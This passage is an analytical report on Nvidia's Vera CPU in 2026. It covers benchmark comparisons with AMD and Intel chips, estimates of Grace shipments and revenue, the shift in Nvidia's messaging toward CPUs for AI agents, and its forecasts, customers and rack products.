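The first outside tests appeared on 26 May 2026, about two months before the white paper. Nvidia invited Michael Larabel, who runs the Linux hardware testing site Phoronix, to use a Vera at its headquarters in Santa Clara (Larabel, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*). The chip had a rated power of 450 watts, and its memory used about 50 watts or less. The system ran a version of Ubuntu Linux modified by Nvidia, with a very recent release of GCC that supports Olympus.

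Larabel ran the tests, but Nvidia decided what kinds of work they could cover, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike*. They included compiling code, running Python and running Java. NVIDIA itself wrote that the tests centered on the agent workloads Vera was designed for. The averages, as Wccftech reported them, were:

| Compared with | Cores | Vera's average lead |
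|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | 63% |
| AMD EPYC 9575F | 64 | 10% |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 55% |

The 10% lead is the most useful figure here because the 9575F is the x86 chip that competes most directly with Vera on speed per core. AMD released it in 2024 and rates it at 400 watts. Vera's rated power is 12.5% higher, which slightly exceeds its lead in speed, although including memory power would put Vera ahead on performance per watt. Either way, these results don't suggest that Vera delivers close to twice the performance per watt.

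Vera also has 38% more cores than the 9575F, so in a test that kept every core busy, a 10% lead would mean that AMD's cores were individually faster. This may not contradict the SPEC results. Intel's chip finished well behind despite its 128 cores, so many of the tests probably didn't use all the cores well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* concluded that Vera was highly competitive with AMD and Intel, at least in the kinds of work Nvidia was targeting.

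Nvidia had advertised twice Grace's performance for Vera, but the average gain was 63%. Vera's maximum rated power is at least 80% higher than Grace's, so it may do less work per watt at full power. Nvidia could reply that Grace was already very efficient and that Vera's customers care more about speed.

Vera sustained 90% of its theoretical memory bandwidth in STREAM, a test that moves large amounts of data through memory. NVIDIA reported that this was the highest share of any CPU Phoronix had tested.

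In October, Phoronix published a second set of tests, using scientific programs. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026), Phoronix compared a server with two Veras to servers with two EPYC 9575Fs, two EPYC 9755s and two Xeon 6980Ps. The last two servers had 256 cores each, while the Vera server had 176. The programs included OpenFOAM, the airflow simulator on which Grace had done well, and WRF, which forecasts the weather. ServerNews called the result a win for Vera. The German site TweakPC noted in *NVIDIA* that Vera was strongest in programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth.

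These tests are more useful to scientific buyers than Nvidia's white paper, which covers only SPEC's integer programs. Scientific work consists mostly of floating-point arithmetic, meaning calculations with fractions and very large or small numbers. The tests are less useful to buyers who plan to run agents. Also, all the x86 chips in both rounds were from 2024, while Vera is a 2026 chip.

### Vera against AMD's 2026 chips

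AMD's new server chips, code-named Venice, are a fairer comparison because they are closer to Vera in age, but the direct comparisons come from AMD. In June, before Venice was out, AMD said that a rack of the 256-core version would do 3.3 times as much work as a rack of Veras. The company had no Vera to test. Its methodology description shows that it multiplied Grace's results by 1.63, the average gain in Phoronix's May tests. That average came from programs like compilers and Python, but AMD applied it to workloads including web servers and databases. AMD also assumed 100 kilowatts per rack, which isn't enough to run 256 Veras at full power. Tom's Hardware pointed out that AMD presented the results as being about agents, although the tests covered general data center work.

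After Nvidia published its SPEC scores in July, AMD ran the same programs on Venice with the same version of GCC. Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* gives the scores, all for servers with two CPUs:

| CPU | Total cores | Score | Score per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 176 | 925 | 5.3 |
| AMD Venice, 96 cores each | 192 | 1,210 | 6.3 |
| AMD Venice, 256 cores each | 512 | 2,070 | 4.0 |

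AMD's 96-core Venice is about 20% faster per core than Vera on the measure that Nvidia chose. AMD's Ravi Kuppuswany said the company had expected a lead of at least 10% and hadn't finished tuning. The 256-core version does 2.2 times as much total work as Vera, but about a quarter less per core.

AMD's 96-core chip had a total score 31% higher than Vera's, but AMD listed it at 600 watts, a third more than Vera, so the two are about equal per watt of rated power. Tom's Hardware couldn't match the chip to any product in AMD's range, where the closest model is rated at 500 watts. If a 500-watt chip could reach the same score, AMD would be clearly ahead on efficiency as well.

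The 256-core Venice is rated at 600 watts, which gives it almost 1.7 times Vera's score per watt. Vera's low-power memory narrows the gap. Nvidia estimates that the fastest x86 memory can draw more than 200 watts per CPU. If Venice's memory draws 200 watts and Vera's draws 40, AMD's advantage falls to about 1.4 times. An operator running thousands of small sandboxes that don't each need to finish as soon as possible would get more from the AMD chip.

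Venice also has a third more memory bandwidth than Vera, at 1.6 TB/s according to AMD. With 256 cores, that is only about 6 GB/s per core, less than half of Vera's 13.6. A 96-core version with the same memory would have almost 17 GB/s per core, so customers who want a smaller number of fast cores with plenty of bandwidth could also buy from AMD, without moving any software to Arm.

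## July 2026: how far the server count can be checked, and how Nvidia's message changed

Buck didn't say what period his July estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of standalone Grace servers covered, or how many CPUs a "server" had. But Nvidia and outside analysts have published enough about Grace to narrow the range.

### Shares of the Grace total

Tom's Hardware put total Grace shipments at over 2.5 million, while NVIDIA wrote "nearly 2.5 million shipments to date" on 31 May. The difference is too small to matter here. Standalone Grace products have one or two CPUs, so the same number of servers could account for very different shares of the total:

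| Standalone servers | Share of 2.5 million Graces, two CPUs per server | Share, one CPU per server |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 16% | 8% |
| 500,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 900,000 | 72% | 36% |

The 2.5 million CPUs include those in standalone servers, so Buck's comments only affect how the total divides between standalone servers and GPU systems. Tom's Hardware instead thought they suggested that Nvidia's deployments might be even larger than it had previously disclosed.

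### How many Graces went into GPU systems

One way to estimate this starts from the number of GPUs. In October 2025, Nvidia reported shipping six million Blackwell GPUs so far that year, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025). A Blackwell GPU is a package of two dies (pieces of silicon), and Nvidia was counting the dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, points to small print on Nvidia's slide and converts the figure to three million packages. Nvidia used to count packages, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the switch to dies among the rules of what it calls "Jensen math."

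Grace Blackwell systems have one Grace for every two packages, so three million packages would need at most 1.5 million Graces. Misreading the six million as packages would give 3 million Graces, more than Nvidia had shipped by the following May. Epoch AI separately estimated 2.54 million packages from Nvidia's revenue and typical GPU prices, which would need at most 1.27 million Graces. The 1.5 million and 1.27 million figures are upper limits because some Blackwell GPUs went into eight-GPU servers without Grace.

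Counts of finished racks are more useful because they continue into 2026, and each NVL72 rack has exactly 36 Graces. Morgan Stanley's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026* (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped about 29,000 of these racks in 2025:

$$29{,}000 \times 36 \approx 1.04 \text{ million Graces}$$

For 2026, the bank estimated output of about 8,300 racks in April and forecast 70,000 to 80,000 for the full year. The middle of that forecast is an average of 6,250 a month. It is also unclear when Nvidia's count of 2.5 million ended. "To date" suggests the end of May, but the company may have used figures from its last completed quarter, which ended on 26 April. The table shows what each combination would leave for everything other than NVL72 racks:

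| Count ends | Racks per month in 2026 | Graces in racks since the start of 2025 | Graces left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 6,250 | 1.94 million | 560,000 |
| April | 8,300 | 2.24 million | 260,000 |
| May | 6,250 | 2.17 million | 330,000 |
| May | 8,300 | 2.54 million | None |

None of the four cases has enough Grace CPUs for 900,000 servers, even with one CPU each. Only the first has enough for 500,000 servers, and only if nearly all of them had one CPU. Three of the cases have enough for 200,000 servers with one CPU each, but only the first has enough if each server had two, which would take 400,000 CPUs.

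Standalone servers can't have used all of the leftover Graces, either. Some went into Grace Hopper, the older GPU system, which has one Grace per GPU. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, but doesn't say how many were in Grace Hopper modules. If 5% were, they would account for 200,000 of the leftover Graces. Nvidia also ships chips to manufacturers before the racks are finished, and those Graces would be in Nvidia's total but not in Morgan Stanley's count.

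Some smaller products make the total harder to interpret. Nvidia describes the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, as a small configuration of Grace Blackwell, so Nvidia may count its CPU as a Grace. BlueField-4, a processor that handles networking and storage, contains a 64-core Grace. It was due to debut in Vera Rubin racks, which only began shipping in August, so it can't have added much to the total by May.

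These estimates are too rough to prove Buck wrong. If Morgan Stanley's rack count were 10% too high, the number of Graces left over would grow by roughly 200,000. The bank's estimate for 2025 rose by about 6%, from the 27,300 racks in Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) to 29,000 the following May. Nvidia also had about six more weeks to ship standalone servers between its May announcement and Buck's remark.

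Still, the low end of "hundreds of thousands" is much more plausible than the high end. A total of 200,000 to 300,000 servers would fit if most had one CPU. Buck may also have meant CPUs rather than servers. Many of these machines may be new, because in February Meta and Nvidia called Meta's order the first large-scale deployment of Grace without GPUs.

### The $5 billion in Grace revenue

On 26 August 2026, about five weeks after Tom's Hardware published Buck's remark, Kress said Grace revenue had exceeded $5 billion over the previous twelve months (Nvidia, *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). She didn't say whether this included Graces sold inside GPU systems.

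If it did, the $5 billion would come to about $2,500 per Grace, since Morgan Stanley's figures suggest that racks alone used around 2 million Graces in those twelve months. That price seems low for a 72-core server CPU sold with its memory, but Nvidia has some freedom in how it divides a module's price between the CPU and the GPUs.

Outside price estimates don't help much with this. Epoch AI cites an HSBC estimate of $60,000 to $70,000 for a GB200 superchip, which has one Grace and two GPUs. Huang said in 2024 that a single Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Two GPUs at those prices would cost $60,000 to $80,000, which leaves little or nothing for Grace.

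If the $5 billion covered only standalone products, then at $10,000 per Grace, including memory, Nvidia would have sold 500,000 standalone CPUs in a year, enough for 250,000 two-CPU servers. This matches Buck's remark quite well, but it would use up almost all the leftover Graces in the most generous case above. At $5,000 each, Nvidia would have sold a million CPUs, which is more than the rack estimates leave over.

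The broader reading is more likely. Kress went on to say that Vera, "as a stand-alone product," would expand Nvidia's market further. In May, she had described the market for standalone CPUs as one that Nvidia had "never addressed before," which would be a strange way to describe a business with $5 billion in yearly sales. But Nvidia's labels are too inconsistent to settle the question. Huang said in May that the $20 billion forecast was for standalone CPUs, but in August Kress applied it to "total server CPUs."

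Under either interpretation, Grace was a small part of Nvidia's business. A year of Grace sales came to about 6% of the company's $89 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended in July.

### What the servers do

Buck said customers used standalone Grace servers for data processing rather than for running websites. For example, a retailer might want to know which products people buy together. A server reads a year of purchase records, matches each purchase with a product list, and counts the combinations. It does little arithmetic on each record but reads a huge number of them, so fast memory helps a lot. A web server mostly handles small, separate requests, which an operator can often serve more cheaply with many modest cores.

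Data processing can be part of AI work without involving agents. On the August call, Huang described preparing the training data as the first of four phases in the life of an AI model. Some Grace servers may do this, for example by removing duplicate pages from web text. Buck didn't say how much of the work was for AI.

Agents can also create data processing work indirectly. For example, an agent that looks up last month's sales queries a database, which might run on a Grace server. But the demand Buck described began before the recent rise of agents.

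The shipment count is therefore weak evidence about whether agents need more CPUs. Quarterly sales would be better evidence, especially if they rose sharply as companies began to use agents. Even then, it would be unclear how much of Meta's order was for agents, since its Grace servers were also for back-end work.

### From replacing CPUs to selling them

For years, Nvidia had encouraged customers to move work off CPUs. In November 2025, on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang said the first of three big changes in computing was the move "from CPU general purpose computing to GPU-accelerated computing." He said companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on cloud computing for non-AI software, including data processing and scientific simulations. Much of this software had once run only on CPUs, and he said it was "now rapidly shifting to CUDA GPUs."

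Agents were already part of Nvidia's message in November, when Kress listed "agentic applications" as another of the three changes and named companies whose agent products were growing quickly. But Kress's prepared remarks didn't present agents as a reason to buy more CPUs. They included an example of the older argument, Palantir's data software, which had previously run only on CPUs and was adding support for Nvidia's GPUs.

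By the launch of Vera, Huang was describing the CPU as central to AI. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces full production for Vera CPU shipping later this year* quotes his statement that "the CPU is no longer simply supporting the model; it's driving it." This is an odd description of an agent, because the output of the model on the GPU normally determines the next step, and the CPU carries it out.

Nvidia repeated its older message on the May 2026 earnings call. Kress gave two reasons for the rapid construction of AI data centers, and the first was that the largest cloud workloads "continue to transition from CPU to GPU-based accelerating computing." Later in the speech, Kress said agents and reinforcement learning offered "new growth opportunities for CPUs." Both claims can be true if agents create new CPU work faster than old work moves to GPUs, as with Huang's plan to move agents' tools onto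 GPUs.

In July, Nvidia held separate briefings on Vera for analysts and reporters, which Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research described in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026). Nvidia's Hannah Coutand said that "agentic AI is putting CPU back on the critical path," the chain of steps that determines how long a job takes. A program is on that path when the agent must wait for it to finish, and a faster CPU may then shorten the task. Speeding up a program that runs while the model is still working on something else may save no time.

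Nvidia had already described code compilation, Python and database work as "on the critical path of modern AI factories" in its 31 May announcement. In July, it added a history to explain the word "back." According to Kerravala, Nvidia argued that cloud companies had wanted more cores at lower cost, so core counts had grown roughly ninefold while single-thread speed had only doubled.

Nine times as many cores, each twice as fast, could do up to 18 times as much work in total, which would be very good for a cloud company with many separate customers. But if an agent is waiting for one program to finish, that program would run at most twice as fast. This is a reasonable argument for faster cores, as long as the agent's programs spend their time calculating rather than waiting.

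Buck made a similar point about speed in July, saying that agents had made CPUs "much more integral," especially in how quickly they could answer individual requests, according to Outlook Respawn. The Grace sales he described were for data processing, so Nvidia's July statements combined past sales for that work with a forecast of demand from agents.

Nvidia's stated ambitions also varied. Coutand said the company "didn't set out to go win CPUs" and had designed Vera because the CPU was becoming a bottleneck. Two months earlier, Kress had told investors that CPU sales were setting Nvidia up to become "the world-leading CPU supplier." In August, the goal was the more modest "one of the world's leading server CPU suppliers."

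### Investors and engineering

Nvidia had a financial reason to talk about CPUs in July. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had lost about $1 trillion in market value since its peak earlier in the year, as investors turned to CPU makers such as Intel. If shareholders believed agents would shift spending from GPUs to CPUs, Nvidia could reassure them by showing that it sold both. In its headline, Tom's Hardware described the company as pivoting its messaging.

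Investors were already asking about this in May, when Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya questioned Huang about CPUs. Arya mentioned "a lot of excitement around CPU for agentic applications" and talk of CPUs outnumbering GPUs. An answer that agents needed more of both was good for Nvidia, whether or not it was true.

But enthusiasm for CPU makers may not explain the whole fall in Nvidia's value. On the August call, Arya asked about Nvidia's large financial commitments and about AI labs designing their own chips. Kress acknowledged investors' concerns about profit margins, which were under pressure from rising memory prices, and defended Nvidia's financial support for AI labs that buy its products, which she said some people would call "circular financing." Any of these concerns could make investors less willing to hold Nvidia shares.

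Another commercial reason is that many data centers have a fixed supply of electricity, so Nvidia can earn more from each one by supplying more of the equipment inside. In August, Kress estimated Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity at $18 billion with the Hopper generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The Vera Rubin figure covers CPUs, networking and other chips as well as GPUs. Kerravala, who was enthusiastic about Vera, thought Nvidia could use its strength in GPUs to get its own CPU into customers' systems.

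The timing of Vera's development counts against the idea that Nvidia invented its CPU strategy in 2026 to please investors. Designing a server core takes years, and Kress said in November 2025 that Nvidia had already received the first Vera Rubin chips from its manufacturers. Nvidia had also offered Grace without a GPU since 2022, and its GPU systems needed fast host CPUs well before agents became common.

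That history explains why Nvidia built Vera, but not why it promoted the chip so heavily as a product for agents. Agents gave the company a new reason to sell the chip separately from its GPUs, and their growth may explain some of the timing. On the August call, Huang said he believed most AI use had become agentic within the previous month. He gave no data, but if he was right, a new emphasis on CPUs in mid-2026 would make sense even without pressure from investors.

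The studies of coding agents also give the technical argument some support, because tools often took a substantial part of the running time. But Nvidia's emphasis changed much faster than the hardware did between November and July, and investors' interest in CPUs was probably a major reason.

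## July to December 2026: rivals, market forecasts and Nvidia's sales

By mid-2026, Nvidia, Intel and AMD were all arguing that AI agents would need more CPUs. They disagreed about which chips agents would need, and estimates of the market's size varied widely.

### How big the market might be

Nvidia gave the largest estimate. In May, Kress said Vera "opens a brand new $200 billion opportunity," according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Earnings Spotlight* (2026), which gives no year for the figure. The figure is a total addressable market, an estimate of all the yearly sales a product could compete for. It is ten times the CPU revenue Nvidia forecast for itself on the same call.

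Other industry estimates put the server CPU market at about $120 billion to $170 billion by 2030. In April, Morgan Stanley estimated that agents could add as much as $60 billion to the market. Its estimate is the most useful of these for judging Nvidia's case, because the others include CPUs for databases, websites and all other server work. If both sets of estimates are about right, agents would account for at most 35% to 50% of the market in 2030.

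Nvidia's figure may be higher because it covers more products. In May, Huang's list of uses for Vera included storage and security systems, which come with network adapters and software as well as a CPU.

At $10,000 per CPU, including memory, the $200 billion would buy 20 million CPUs a year. Nvidia's rack of 256 Veras needs about 125 kilowatts, so 20 million Veras would need almost 10 gigawatts. Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, that "neoclouds," the newer companies that rent out AI computing, would have a total of about 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Some of the new CPUs would replace old servers and use their power, and a higher price would mean fewer chips, but $200 billion a year still looks like a distant upper limit.

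### Intel, AMD and the cloud companies' own chips

Intel was still ahead of Nvidia in CPU sales. Martin projected Intel's 2026 data center revenue at $27.1 billion, mostly from CPUs. This relied on Intel's forecast that fourth-quarter sales would rise by a mid-teens percentage from the third quarter, which is fast growth for such an established business.

Martin compared this with Nvidia's $20 billion and concluded that Nvidia could come close to Intel. But the $20 billion was a forecast from May, while most of Intel's figure was actual sales by December. Nvidia's CPU revenue probably also includes memory, which buyers of Intel's chips usually pay for separately. If memory made up a third of the price of a Vera, Nvidia's comparable figure would be about $13 billion, or half of Intel's.

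Nvidia's position looks much weaker in units. Server makers ship more than ten million servers a year. If Buck's "hundreds of thousands" of standalone Grace servers meant 300,000, they would equal less than 3% of one year's shipments. Nvidia shipped them over several years, so its yearly share was smaller.

AMD and Intel agreed with Nvidia that agents need more CPUs. AMD responded with its Venice chips, promoting the 256-core version for the most work per rack and the 96-core version for speed per core. Intel emphasized the ratio of CPUs to GPUs and the large amount of existing x86 software. If they are right about demand, both companies can sell many more CPUs without winning customers back from Nvidia.

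Amazon, Google and Microsoft are harder for Nvidia to win over because each designs its own Arm CPU (Graviton, Axion and Cobalt). They have already moved a lot of software to Arm, which makes Vera easier to adopt, but they can get an Arm chip without paying Nvidia's profit margin. Arm has also announced its own data center chip.

Amazon did agree to buy standalone Veras. Kress announced in August that AWS would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, along with Vera CPUs, "some integrated with Rubin, others stand-alone." She didn't say how many CPUs. As with Meta's order in February, the CPUs were part of a much larger GPU deal, so it is hard to tell how much Amazon wanted the CPUs themselves. But Amazon could have used Graviton for all its CPU-only servers, so its decision to buy even some standalone Veras is some evidence for Nvidia's case.

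Google and Microsoft had Vera Rubin racks running by November, according to Nvidia's results announcement, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Those racks use Vera as the host CPU. Google and Microsoft were not among the nine companies the announcement named as using or building with Vera CPUs.

### What Nvidia disclosed about CPU revenue

Nvidia published two sets of quarterly results between August and November, and neither gave a separate figure for standalone CPU revenue. What Nvidia's executives did say about CPU sales changed over the year:

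| Call | Statement about CPU sales | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| May | "Visibility" to nearly $20 billion in revenue this fiscal year | "Total CPU revenue" (Kress); standalone only (Huang) |
| August | "Demand for" about $20 billion; revenue to more than double next fiscal year | "Total server CPUs" |
| November | Revenue to more than double next fiscal year | Total CPU revenue |

Nvidia's change in August from forecasting revenue to citing demand matters because it couldn't make enough chips. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Kress said Nvidia "continue[d] to see" this demand, as if the forecast hadn't changed, but she no longer said by when it would become revenue.

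The wording also moved away from Huang's answer in May, because "total server CPUs" would normally include host CPUs.

Kress presented the November results as interim chief executive because Huang had resigned on 12 November. Huang was chief executive again by December. According to an abridged Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), Kress said agents were creating extraordinary demand for CPUs, far more than the industry could supply. In that version, Kress repeated the forecast that CPU revenue would more than double but didn't mention the $20 billion.

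A different $20 billion did appear in November. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems brought in nearly that much in their first quarter of shipments, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The two figures are easy to confuse, but this revenue came from whole systems, in which GPUs are the most important part.

The number of Veras in those systems can't be calculated. Blackwood (2026) noted in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia disclosed neither the number of systems nor their average price. If each rack cost $5 million, for example, $20 billion would buy 4,000 racks containing 144,000 Veras. At $10,000 each, those CPUs would account for only $1.4 billion of the total.

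Nvidia's results give indirect signs that standalone Vera sales may have been too slow to reach $20 billion by the end of January. Data center revenue rose from $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July to $107.6 billion in the next one, according to NVIDIA (2026). Standalone Veras had only begun to reach customers in quantity around August, so they would have needed to average close to $10 billion a quarter, about half of the $18.6 billion increase. But in the translated remarks, Kress credited the growth to Vera Rubin, Grace Blackwell and AI labs that were starting to build their own data centers, and a new CPU business of that size would surely have been worth mentioning too.

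Standalone sales in that quarter were therefore probably well below $10 billion. Nvidia could still catch up in the final quarter, which has an extra week. It forecast $130 billion in total revenue for that quarter. But it seems more likely that some of the $20 billion will slip into the following year, or that the figure always included host CPUs.

The forecast that CPU revenue will "more than double" in fiscal 2028 depends on the same missing figure for fiscal 2027. It means over $40 billion if fiscal 2027 revenue reaches $20 billion, but over $24 billion if it reaches only $12 billion. Part of the increase may come from higher prices. Kress said in August that memory costs had risen more than Nvidia expected and that its own price increases would take effect early in fiscal 2028. Each Vera can have up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, so revenue could grow much faster than the number of chips.

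Even the higher figure would make CPUs a small part of Nvidia's revenue. Revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and the company's forecast for the fourth add up to about $424 billion, and $20 billion is 4.7% of that. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, which implies revenue of about $740 billion. CPU sales of $40 billion would be 5.4% of that total.

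### New customers for Vera

In May, OpenAI was "exploring" Vera. By November, Nvidia listed OpenAI among the companies "building with" the chip, along with CoreWeave, Meta, Nebius, Nscale and Verda. This is firmer evidence of demand from agents than Nvidia had in the spring, because OpenAI runs a great many agents. Nvidia again gave no quantities.

Anthropic wasn't on the list. It had obtained more Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin capacity through cloud companies, and those systems use Nvidia's CPUs as hosts, but Nvidia didn't report that Anthropic had adopted standalone Vera CPUs.

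Meta's plans had also become more closely connected to agents. Its Muse agent passed 10 million installations in the United States and Canada within six weeks of launch. Nvidia said Meta planned to deploy more Vera Rubin systems and Vera CPUs for training, inference and agents, whereas the February statements about Meta's Grace servers hadn't mentioned agents.

In August, Kress said Nvidia already had purchase orders for Vera Rubin from "every major hyperscaler." For standalone Vera, she said only that Nvidia expected them all to deploy it. Shipments to Oracle and SpaceXAI had begun, and AWS was due to receive its first chips that quarter.

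In November, Kress also gave a statistic on the growth of agents, which Huang hadn't done in August. According to the translation, agents now accounted for about 80% of tokens, but it isn't clear which tokens this covered. The remark came just after figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and OpenRouter's customers may use agents more than most people do.

Kress added that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. This could make the price of CPUs more important to companies that run agents. If a company spends $90 on tokens and $10 on sandboxes for a batch of tasks, a 60% cut in token prices reduces its token bill to $36 and raises the sandboxes' share of the total from 10% to 22%. The company may respond by looking for cheaper sandboxes rather than faster ones.

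The CPU shortage makes these customer announcements harder to interpret. A customer may take Vera because other chips are scarce, not because it prefers Vera, which may also have been true of Meta's Grace order.

### A Vera rack for scientific computing

On 16 November, NVIDIA (2026) announced a liquid-cooled rack of 192 Vera CPUs for scientific work such as climate modeling and molecular simulation. The rack is meant for programs that nobody has adapted to run on GPUs. Each tray is about 4.4 centimeters high and has eight CPUs. The rack has about 300 terabytes of memory and 16,896 cores, almost a third as many as the Isambard 3 supercomputer.

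The rack differs from Nvidia's 256-CPU rack for agents mainly in its network. An agent's sandbox can usually work alone, but in a weather simulation each processor calculates one region of the atmosphere and needs the latest results from neighboring regions at every step, so the slowest exchange delays all the processors. Nvidia uses InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, and its switches help combine results. The chassis, power supply and cooling come from Nvidia's NVL72 GPU racks, which should make the new rack easier to install for anyone who already has those.

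Nvidia said that in its own tests, Vera had 1.9 times the performance of x86 chips. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that the tests used OpenFOAM, an airflow simulator, and that Vera had 2.4 times the performance per watt.

This result is believable for a program that depends so much on memory speed. Vera has about 2.4 times as much memory bandwidth per watt of rated power as AMD's EPYC 9755. Programs that spend more of their time on arithmetic should gain less. In August, Kress had claimed that Vera had five times the bandwidth per watt of any other data center CPU. The figures give roughly that ratio if only the memory's power is counted.

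The German climate computing center DKRZ has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, HLRE-5. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will sell the racks from early 2027, so those sales can't add much to the $20 billion. Isambard 3 had been running on standalone Graces for almost two years when 24/7 Wall St. called the product the first standalone CPU attack on x86 in scientific computing.

Nvidia also called the rack a system for "agentic science." The older reasons for buying Grace, memory bandwidth and low power consumption, better explain DKRZ's order. Research centers are also used to recompiling their own programs, so switching from x86 is easier for them than for most businesses.

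### Vera RTX Pro servers and the x86 standard

On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced a product for those businesses, the Vera RTX Pro Server, which combines Vera CPUs with two or eight RTX Pro Blackwell GPUs. Companies including Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will sell it, and the first systems are due in the first half of 2027. Because it is a GPU server, it won't add to Nvidia's standalone CPU sales.

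The servers are air-cooled, come in standard sizes and use much less power than a Vera Rubin rack, so a company can put one in an ordinary server room. Martin wrote that until then Vera had been available only in rack-scale systems. If so, the standard Vera servers that Nvidia had promised for the autumn were late.

Nvidia advertised the new server as up to 200 times as fast as servers with only x86 CPUs. That comparison is for programs that use CUDA-X, Nvidia's GPU software libraries, so most of the speedup comes from the GPUs. A buyer choosing between Vera and Xeon would want to see the same server tested with each CPU, but Martin noted that Nvidia hadn't published such a test.

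The announcement also advanced Huang's goal of moving agents' tools onto GPUs. Along with the server, Nvidia released "agent skills," instructions for agents on using the CUDA-X libraries. An agent that follows them will do more of its data analysis on the GPU and leave less work for the CPU.

Howdyshell of Advizex, the Nvidia partner who expected most businesses to stay with x86 at first, thought Vera could probably prove itself as a standard too, and that better performance, value for money or availability might win over some customers. But he said most businesses are not "the bleeding-edge type" and expected early adopters to buy it first.

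The design of Nvidia's CPU servers removes some of the difficulty of leaving x86. They come in familiar sizes from familiar manufacturers, so a customer can keep the same supplier and support contract. This doesn't help with software, which is the harder part of the switch.

Software compatibility may be less of a problem for agents, because much of what an agent runs in its sandbox, such as Python, Linux tools and common databases, already works on Arm. A company starting a new agent project also has less old software to move than one replacing its payroll server.

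Coding agents are an exception, because an agent that changes a program should test it on the kind of machine that will run it. If the company's own servers are x86, tests in a sandbox on Vera may miss a bug or report one that doesn't exist, as with the "char" problem that Isambard 3's users had to fix. The company would also have to rebuild any x86 sandbox images. It could run the tests on a separate x86 machine, but then Vera would do less of the work.

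Slow adoption by ordinary businesses wouldn't hurt Nvidia much in the short run. In August, Kress said sales of equipment for companies' own premises had reached $8 billion over twelve months in the car industry and $7 billion in financial services, manufacturing and health care combined. Hyperscalers spent $49 billion with Nvidia in a single quarter. For the next year or two, Nvidia's CPU sales will depend mostly on a few very large customers that can move their own software to Arm. Several of them can also design their own chips.
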